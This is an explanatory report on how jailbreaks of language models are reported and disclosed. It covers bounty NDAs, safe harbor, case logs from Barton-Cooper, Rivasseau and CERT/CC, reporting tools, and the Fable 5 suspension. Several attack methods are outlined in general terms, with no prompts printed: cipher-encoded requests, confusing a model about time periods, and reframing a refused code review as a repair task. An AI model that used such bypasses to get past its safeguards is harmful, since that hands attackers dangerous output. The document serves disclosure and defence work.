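After a provider fixes a jailbreak, close variants may still work, and the same prompts may work on other companies' models. That risk can justify withholding the exact prompts, but it does not obviously justify barring a researcher from saying that a universal jailbreak existed, when the provider learned of it and how long the fix took.

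### The criticism of NDAs and private grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements can silence researchers indefinitely. A software embargo, by contrast, ends after a few months and lets the finder tell other affected companies in private. Anthropic's published summary supports their reading, since it covers fixed jailbreaks and gives no end date for the restriction. OpenAI's summary covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications" and also gives no end date. Neither summary reproduces the contract, and both companies could grant permission in individual cases.

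For ordinary security flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks finders to keep a flaw secret while the company works on it, and promises to agree on a timetable for disclosure once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. The policy excludes jailbreaks, so participants in the biology bounty are not promised a similar route to publication. The greater danger of biological information may explain only part of this difference, because that danger lies mainly in the prompts and answers, while the NDA also covers findings and communications.

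The agreements may also prevent participants from warning other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the legal position as ambiguous when one jailbreak works on several providers' models, because the terms do not clearly allow a participant to tell the other providers. A researcher could contact every provider before submitting to any bounty, but might then lose a reward that depends on the jailbreak being new.

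The other complaint is about grading. A provider that advertises its resistance to attack has a reason to underrate successful attacks, and outsiders cannot check a score against an unpublished rubric. Under Anthropic's terms, the rubric is internal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want providers to publish rubrics that an expert in the field could apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. They establish the motive for underrating reports but give no count of reports that a provider scored too low, which would be hard to compile while participants are bound to secrecy.

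Both critics know the reporting process first-hand, which few outsiders do. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research non-profit MATS, has reported jailbreaks to providers. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, including OpenAI, before release. But both would benefit from wider access, public credit and better-paid reporting, so their account of the process deserves more weight than their judgement that providers' motives are mainly reputational.

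Some of their complaints apply more to other companies than to OpenAI and Anthropic, the two with bounties. They ask for reporting routes that stay open all year, but both companies' biology programmes now accept applications continuously. They also write that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's public form nominally provides one for biological threats. This complaint still holds for researchers who want a promise that someone will reply, assess the report and let them publish.

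They also quote commenters on the discussion site Hacker News who objected to the NDA in OpenAI's biology bounty, including one who was interested in the subject but reluctant to sign. Because the commenters are self-selected, their comments don't show how many capable testers the NDA deters.

### The legal position of a tester

Jailbreak research usually requires the tester to ask for output that the provider forbids. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that probing for harmful output violates developers' usage policies, whatever the tester's purpose. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automatic data collection, bans that a provider could read broadly enough to cover a large experiment. The provider can respond by closing the tester's account or, in principle, by suing.

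Reporting policies seldom clarify the legal risk to researchers. In the survey by Piao and colleagues, 36% of the policies that did not mention AI had a section on legal compliance. Three-quarters of those sections contained only an instruction to obey applicable laws, without naming any.

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In 2024 Longpre and others proposed one for AI testing that would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as legal action. In 2025, 34 authors published a paper, summarised by Longpre and Appel, with legal wording that providers can adopt. Under this wording, a provider would take no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testing. The 34 authors also ask providers to accept anonymous reports, which would help people who fear losing their accounts.

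A provider that promises not to sue testers may still suspend their accounts, because automated systems can act long before a lawyer or a member of the safety team looks at the case. To protect an honest tester's account, the provider has to know in advance which accounts belong to testers, or restore access quickly when someone appeals. Anthropic makes bounty participants register for its API with a special HackerOne email address, which presumably helps it to recognise them. These participants are therefore the testers it can most easily protect from a ban, but they have agreed not to publish.

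Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. Such a clause may not protect a jailbreak researcher if the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. OpenAI addressed this problem explicitly in its older rules by refusing to pay for jailbreaks but promising safe harbor for research on model issues if it followed the policy.

That promise applied only if researchers kept the details of vulnerabilities confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The rules did not make clear whether this condition covered jailbreaks, which people had to report elsewhere. If it did, a researcher who published after 90 days without a reply could still have lost the protection.

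HackerOne now records a separate "AI safe harbor" alongside its general one. The entry for a vulnerability programme that Anthropic has since closed lists the general safe harbor as active and leaves the AI field empty. The empty field doesn't show that Anthropic refused the protection, and the programme has moved to the company's current bounty, so the entry is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a jailbreak tester today.

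### How bans and NDAs prevent replication

To reproduce a jailbreak that got nearly all the test questions answered in Anthropic's bounty, another team would need the prompt, the questions, the identity of the model and the standard by which Anthropic judged the answers. The participant who found the jailbreak does not have that standard and may not disclose the other three without permission. The model alias also changes to follow Anthropic's latest model and classifiers, so even the participant might be unable to repeat the result a few months later.

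The team could try to replicate the finding with its own prompts and questions, but the participant may not say what kind of jailbreak it was. Published research may therefore omit some of the most effective attacks. The size of this gap depends on how many strong jailbreaks are submitted to bounty programs and how often providers consent to publication, but the terms don't include either figure.

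Account bans can also stop an experiment partway through. Suppose a team plans to send 200 harmful requests and the provider suspends its account after 60, of which 12 (20%) have succeeded. The success rate for all 200 could have been anywhere from 6%, if every remaining request had failed, to 76%, if every one had succeeded. The team cannot assume that the first 60 represent the rest, particularly if it sent the requests subject by subject.

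Opening a second account after a ban is not a proper solution. OpenAI's safety bounty lists evading suspensions and bans among the flaws to report, so the team would be committing one abuse to study another. The new account might also have different access, in which case the two parts of the experiment would test different systems. A team can limit the damage from a ban by sending its requests in random order, so that the completed part is a fair sample of the whole, and by publishing the point at which the ban occurred.

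The threat of a ban also makes repeat tests less attractive than original ones, because a team takes the same risk with its account to confirm somebody else's finding as to make a new one. A university department that shares one organisational account could also lose access for unrelated projects.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Other teams could then replicate the claim with new prompts, although they could not reproduce the original result. The proposal also includes an exception for reports to government bodies, so a government institute with its own agreement for access to the model could check the original result using the same prompts.

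## How reports to several providers went

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has several reports to make, and the companies have different forms and differ on what counts as a flaw. Barton-Cooper in 2025 and a researcher at McGill University in 2026 contacted the companies directly. In two other cases, CERT/CC contacted the companies on the finders' behalf.

### A universal jailbreak from a safety project

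In August 2025 Barton-Cooper was building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly act against their users. To get training examples, Barton-Cooper wrote a prompt that made models produce realistic records of such misbehaviour, and planned to release the code. On 9 September Barton-Cooper began to wonder whether someone could misuse the prompt. Two or three hours of changes turned it into a reliable universal jailbreak on one model. Within about three days it had worked on three of the four leading models of the time, with no adjustment for any of them.

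Barton-Cooper began reporting the jailbreak that month, using official channels where they existed and personal contacts elsewhere. In October, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, with screenshots and redacted evidence that a model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the only response was an automated reply.

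Barton-Cooper says that some developers have since fixed the weakness and others have released new models without addressing it. It is hard to tell from later tests which of these a developer did. With reasoning at the lowest setting tested, the jailbreak succeeded on 96% of requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% to Gemini 3 Pro, 34% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16% to Gemini 3.5 Flash. This gradual decline looks more like general improvement than a block aimed at the reported prompt, which would probably have cut the rate more abruptly. Three newer Anthropic models gave no harmful answers, but better training and classifiers unrelated to the report could explain that.

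SpaceXAI's silence is also ambiguous. Its Grok models later became much more resistant to the jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper thinks the company may have acted on the email but cannot confirm it. Resistance to one jailbreak also does not show that a model is well protected. Grok 4.5 gave Barton-Cooper only one partly harmful answer in two runs of 179 requests, but FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held under the same conditions. These results support the claim that protection is uneven, but the test is not fully independent of the two critics because Gleave runs FAR.AI.

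Barton-Cooper published the results in 2026, at least ten months after the first reports, but left out the prompt, which was the main danger because anyone could have used it immediately. Earlier papers had already described every technique in the prompt, and the results for each model could help defenders and inform the public. Government AI institutes and affected companies can apply for a fuller version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

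Barton-Cooper was unsure how much detail was safe to share, and acknowledged that naming the weakest models also helps attackers choose targets. Secrecy may not have delayed attackers much, because a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny independently published a prompt based on a similar idea, which worked on GPT-5.2.

The redactions limit what readers can check. In one experiment, Barton-Cooper removed each of the prompt's six components in turn. Without the first component, the success rate fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but was still 47% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing the sixth made almost no difference on any model. The published account identifies the components only by number, so another team cannot test whether the same ones matter on newer models.

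### The cipher study's log

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a jailbreak in which the user and the model communicate in a simple cipher, which classifiers do not recognise as harmful because it looks like nonsense. The attack worked to some degree on models from three companies, and the paper includes a log of what happened when Rivasseau reported it.

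| Company | Reports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Email to the user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May | No meaningful feedback |
| OpenAI | Content report form on 20 May | Replies within days |
| Google | Gemini's built-in reporting tool, twice on 20 May | None |

Rivasseau found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic and so looked up safety researchers' email addresses in the company's papers. One researcher replied, received a detailed report on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and promised to pass it to the relevant teams.

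Barton-Cooper and Gleave also found that they needed personal contacts to draw attention to a finding, and most researchers have none. Even with contacts, the results were mixed. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

Rivasseau used an ordinary web form to send OpenAI a word-for-word transcript of a successful attack on GPT-5.5. Support staff replied with thanks and forwarded the findings to the responsible teams. Google did not respond to Rivasseau's report, which included details and screenshots. Its silence may have as much to do with its reporting tool as with its view of the attack, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the tool neither acknowledges reports nor lets senders track them.

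By 5 June, after Rivasseau had reported the attack, Gemini 3 Flash seemed to give shorter and less harmful answers to it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model to return an error when a customer tries to switch reasoning off. The attack worked only with reasoning off, and Rivasseau's report had recommended making reasoning compulsory. Rivasseau would like to believe that the report influenced Anthropic.

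The timing makes that doubtful. If the Anthropic researcher received the report only after the second email, at most 20 days passed before the release of a model that must have been in preparation for much longer. Rivasseau also mentions an existing trend towards compulsory reasoning. The evidence for a change at Google is weak too, because it rests on an impression of the answers' length and detail. The original success rates came from only five attempts each, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as about 57%.

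Rivasseau delayed publication until September and still withholds the code, saying it will be safe to release "once it is useless". By then, nobody will be able to use it to confirm the results on the same hosted models. The paper explains the method and outlines the program, so a capable reader could probably rebuild the attack sooner. But few models may be suitable for a repeat test. Older ones such as GPT-4.1 produced gibberish because they could not handle the cipher, users cannot switch off reasoning in Fable 5, and Anthropic had already marked Sonnet 4 for retirement.

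### Two cases that went through CERT/CC

In November 2024, Dave Kuszmar discovered a ChatGPT jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit because it confused the model about historical periods. SC Media reports that Kuszmar went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that runs its security bounty, and US authorities including the FBI showed no interest. Both outlets rely on the news site BleepingComputer, so their accounts are not independent.

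CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January, 45 days later. Its staff had reproduced the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their prompt and displayed a warning that it violated the usage policies, but still answered it, several times in a row. An automated judge that checked only for the policy warning would have counted these runs as failed attacks.

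In the same note, CERT/CC says that OpenAI has mitigated the flaw and quotes a spokesperson thanking the finder. However, OpenAI's entry further down lists its status as unknown and records no statement. CERT/CC describes no test after the fix, so the claim that the fix worked seems to rest on OpenAI's word.

The second case involved many more companies. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers Inception, a jailbreak Kuszmar reported, and another from Jacob Liddle. Inception worked on eight services and Liddle's on seven, each with almost the same wording from one service to the next. CERT/CC rated each jailbreak low severity on its own but thought the weakness shared across services raised the risk.

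CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. Companies can get very unequal time to respond even when an experienced coordinator handles the reports. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but records no notice to Microsoft.

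According to CERT/CC's note, various companies sent statements and changed their services, but only DeepSeek's entry includes a statement. Other companies may have responded elsewhere, as OpenAI's spokesperson did about Time Bandit. DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protection. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected", so a reader who saw only that label might wrongly conclude that the jailbreak had failed on DeepSeek's model.

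CERT/CC did several things that Kuszmar could not easily have done alone. It had working contacts at seven companies, ran its own tests of Time Bandit, set a publication date that did not require the companies' consent, and created a permanent public record of the date of each notice. It could not make the companies respond, and neither note contains independent evidence that a fix worked.

### How typical these cases are

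Most of this evidence comes from the researchers who reported the jailbreaks, and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to write about it. Suppose researchers send 100 reports, of which 80 get a useful answer and 20 get none. If a quarter of the researchers who got no answer publish an account, but only one in twenty of the others do, there will be five accounts of failure and four of success, even though only a fifth of the reports failed.

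Some accounts are more positive. Rivasseau criticises Anthropic and Google but praises OpenAI in the same log. The team that recovered hidden reasoning from three companies' models in 2026 received acknowledgements, and its attacks later stopped working. The cases in this section show that a serious report can go unanswered, but not how often that happens.

Finders know whether a company replied, but they can only guess why it didn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record that could help someone sue them for negligence. They cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars and OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit developers' liability, which the company later stopped supporting. Neither shows that any company has ignored a jailbreak report for this reason, and a small safety team or a badly designed form could also explain the silence.

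### One report for many recipients

In 2025 Longpre and Appel proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. It would list the system, the times of the tests, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policies the flaw violates. For a harmful output, it would also include how often the output appears, which would help a company decide how much weight to give a failed attempt to reproduce it. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to everyone affected. That could include businesses that have built products on a vulnerable model. Outside researchers often cannot identify these businesses.

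Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations before building a reporting tool. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. The number of questions ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US research organisation. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, which fits Rivasseau's difficulty in finding one.

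Most of the forms also didn't ask specifically for the details developers need to reproduce a flaw: the model version and whether the finder used the app, the API or another company's product. They asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open-ended box. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Companies said they need to know this to decide how urgently to act.

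The tool, called FLARE-AI, works in four steps:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves sexual images of children. In the last case, the tool directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.
2. The finder fills in six required fields and can add more, up to about 30.
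3. The tool produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The finder can download it without sending it to anyone.
4. The tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases that the flaw may concern, and the finder chooses which of them should receive the report.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Their reporting tool could save much of that work, but when they launched it on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

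One of the connected systems is VINCE, the platform Kuszmar used to report Time Bandit. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. CERT/CC had already accepted jailbreak reports from Kuszmar in 2024, although the university presents the new arrangement as the formal pathway that AI had lacked. The main improvement is therefore that researchers may find CERT/CC more easily and can reach other recipients at the same time.

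Sending a working attack to more organisations also increases the chance of a leak. If 12 recipients each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which removes one target for thieves but does not protect the copies that recipients hold. A finder could reduce the risk by sending the prompts only to companies able to fix the flaw, and giving incident databases only a general description.

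During development, security researchers used prototypes of the form to report real flaws they had found earlier, and pointed out confusing terms and missing answer options. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster handling, and leave this to future research. Several of them work for organisations that would receive the reports, including Google, Hugging Face and CERT/CC's parent institute. That should help adoption but makes independent measurement more important.

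### Clearinghouses and private exchanges

FLARE-AI delivers reports but does not assess them. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak against a common standard with help from outside specialists, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. It would also set an embargo and help companies share fixes. When the embargo ended, it would pay the finder from a company-financed fund and help them publish.

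The clearinghouse would also publish how often each model is jailbroken and how long each fix takes. These figures would include the reports that went well, so they would largely solve the problem of relying on accounts from people who find jailbreaks. The proposal's weakness is that companies would have to fund a body that publicises their failures. A single company can make a smaller improvement on its own by letting participants report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks explicitly allows this, while the NDAs for the biology bounties do not clearly allow it.

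0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, already performs some of these functions. It coordinates the disclosure of flaws in other companies' models. It recommends that researchers first send a general summary, and promises to decide within three business days whether the flaw is in scope. This limits how widely a working attack is shared before anyone has agreed to handle it. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* offers $500 for a low-severity flaw and $2,500 for a medium one, and promises payment before publication.

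0DIN's *Public Disclosures* describes each jailbreak in a few sentences, with a severity rating but no prompt. Of ten jailbreaks on the list, all rated low severity, four affect several models and six affect OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3. The list shows that people use the programme, but it does not include the companies' replies or the dates of any fixes. 0DIN also turns validated submissions into tests and findings for customers. This commercial interest may keep the programme funded, but it also means that more people see the details of an attack.

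In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Jailbreaks are among the subjects covered (*FMF Information Sharing*). A member could therefore privately warn the others about a jailbreak that an outsider had reported only to that member.

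The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* states that members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them improve their safeguards. It gives no numbers and no example of a fix that followed. Outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of the jailbreaks they learn about or only a few, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how much members use the channel. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

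In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says developers may also brief governments voluntarily and informally, and calls for clearer legal protections for sharing. Other efforts are at an earlier stage. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports plans for another exchange. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which the Forum proposed in November.

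### An evaluator's rules for giving notice

Organisations that test models regularly can set their disclosure rules before they find anything. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, issued the first version of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026. It wrote the policy to comply with AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities. On that description, two evaluators could both comply while giving companies different amounts of notice.

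Transluce separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability has to be reproducible, widely regarded as undesirable and likely to give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and it must have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses concerning biology or cyberattacks as security vulnerabilities. Behavioural flaws include most other problems, such as flattery, manipulation and poor responses to users in mental distress.

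For a security vulnerability, Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem. It may also tell other companies whose models could have the same weakness. Under the 60-day limit, Rivasseau could have published the attack on OpenAI's and Google's models in July instead of September.

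Transluce decides case by case whether to notify a company of a behavioural flaw before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, immediate publication could help people choose a safer product and would be of little use to attackers. Advance notice might only delay the warning.

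Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix, which could cause disputes over jailbreaks. Rivasseau considers jailbreaks inherently complex to fix, and a company that agreed could argue that a universal jailbreak does not meet the definition. Transluce explicitly names universal jailbreaks, so it seems to side with those who think companies can usually block a reported attack.

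The policy lets Transluce skip advance notice to a company that has retaliated against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor. This gives companies a reason to protect outside testers, but a company's users would bear some of the risk if Transluce published before a fix. An NDA signed in return for special access may also prevent Transluce from following the policy.

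Transluce may also withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer. If the developer trains a classifier to recognise only the examples it received, Transluce can use the others to test whether the weakness remains.

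## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreak severity

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Both Anthropic and the US government learned of the finding, and within about a day Anthropic had withdrawn the model from all customers. Everyone agreed that the bypass worked, but they disagreed about what an attacker could gain from it. Anthropic's main evidence came from running the same tasks on weaker models. It later drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, and the first step is to make the same comparison with weaker models.

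### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations that use it to defend computer systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found the bypass while stress-testing Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other companies' models were also a concern.

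Accounts of the next day conflict. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes officials as saying that at least five other companies had also called the administration, and that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat. A source close to the company, possibly the same one, told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had received no warning before the call.

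At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented for the government to apply export controls to AI models and access to them.

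Amazon has said little in public. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, the researchers were closer to government testers than to outsiders who found a flaw by chance.

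The same article cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Anthropic could have looked for signs of this, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. It mentions no such search in its statements of 12 and 30 June.

The shutdown is weak evidence that the bypass was dangerous, because the government had other reasons to act. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign organisations could use Mythos, and the company was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the decision. A source familiar with the government's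 thinking blamed Anthropic, telling Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Lutnick attributed the change to an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, in a statement quoted in the Fox Business article *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters shows Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

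### Who read the report

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed public account of Amazon's paper, which Anthropic had privately shown to Katie Moussouris, Luta Security's founder. Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

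Moussouris called this ordinary defensive work. But *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in someone else's software. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the night of the shutdown, mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

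Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. As a co-author of the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, Moussouris was well qualified to judge it. Willison (2026) quotes The Atlantic's report that Anthropic was not paying for the review. Still, Anthropic had chosen the reviewer, and the administration did not see the choice as neutral. Kahn reports an unnamed source's claim that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that the choice may have contributed to the export controls.

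About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued from experience that several other models could find flaws in the same way. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the paper. Their letter is therefore informed opinion about what AI models can generally do, not an independent review of Amazon's evidence. The paper was still unpublished when Moussouris discussed it on the Security Conversations podcast episode *Katie Moussouris on the Anthropic Export-Control Mess*, which included a segment on why it had not been published.

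### The rerun on weaker models

Anthropic reran the reported tasks on other models and says that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could produce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos.

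Anthropic's rerun measured how much the jailbreak helped an attacker, whereas most reruns check whether an attack works as often as reported. If an attacker can get the same answer from another model without a bypass, blocking the attack on Fable 5 does not keep that answer from them.

The result is stronger evidence about the flaws tested than about harder ones. If a weaker model finds the same flaws that Fable 5 finds with the bypass, the attacker has gained nothing on those tasks, but the bypass might still help with harder flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Amazon's test may have been easy, because some of the code contained publicly known flaws, which models may have encountered in training. Learning whether the bypass could unlock more would require trying it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic reports no such trial, and Amazon's researchers had not demonstrated one either.

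Anthropic also did not publish the number of vulnerabilities in the rerun, the prompts, the settings or the number of tries per model. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries "could" find it, but its user would need more time than someone whose model succeeds on the first try. The number of false leads matters too, because a list of 200 suspected flaws that includes the real one is much less useful than a correct diagnosis.

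Outsiders could test the general claim by giving the other models code known to be flawed, but they could not reproduce Anthropic's comparison without the paper. For almost three weeks, they could not use Fable 5 at all. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the only independent body known to have tested Fable 5's safeguards after the report. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

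### What the fix did to later tests

According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thinks this is probably impossible. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, which is also part of the Commerce Department, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified that figure, but Anthropic says only that CAISI agreed in general about how strong the safeguards are.

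Anyone who tries the technique on Fable 5 now is testing the new classifier. If 1% of attempts still get through, a tester who makes 50 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing them all fail. Even if they all failed, the tester would learn nothing about the system as it was on 9 June. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives the old classifier to, can repeat the original test.

A tester could also wrongly conclude that the bypass still works. When the classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in the rerun. Someone who saved the answers without checking which model wrote them might mistake a correct list of flaws from Opus 4.8 for a successful bypass. The fix therefore does little to stop people from getting this kind of information, which is consistent with Anthropic's view that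 the information itself was never the danger.

Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. Because attackers are rare, even a low rate would affect many honest users. If one coding request in 10,000 came from an attacker, and the classifier caught 99% of those but also flagged 1% of the rest, then out of a million requests it would catch 99 from attackers and block 9,999 from everyone else, or about 100 honest requests for each malicious one.

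Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic has since blocked the reported technique, so the first prediction holds only if a meaningful fix has to spare legitimate repair work. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the second prediction came true, and that organisations without access to Mythos will suffer most.

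### How the severity scale works

Anthropic has long distinguished minor bypasses from serious ones. It sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that gets an answer to a request in this margin has bypassed the classifier but hasn't reached what Anthropic most wants to protect. Anthropic puts the Amazon bypass in this category and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by 30 June.

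Others may call the same event a jailbreak without qualification. SecurityWeek reported that in the week of the launch, the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing Anthropic's own documentation, reports that UK AISI had also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. A shared scale would at least clarify what each side in such a dispute is claiming.

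In early July, Anthropic published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor works through these steps:

1. **Capability gain.** The assessor compares the jailbroken model's output with what attackers can already get from scanners, public exploit tools and other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a human expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is 0, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.
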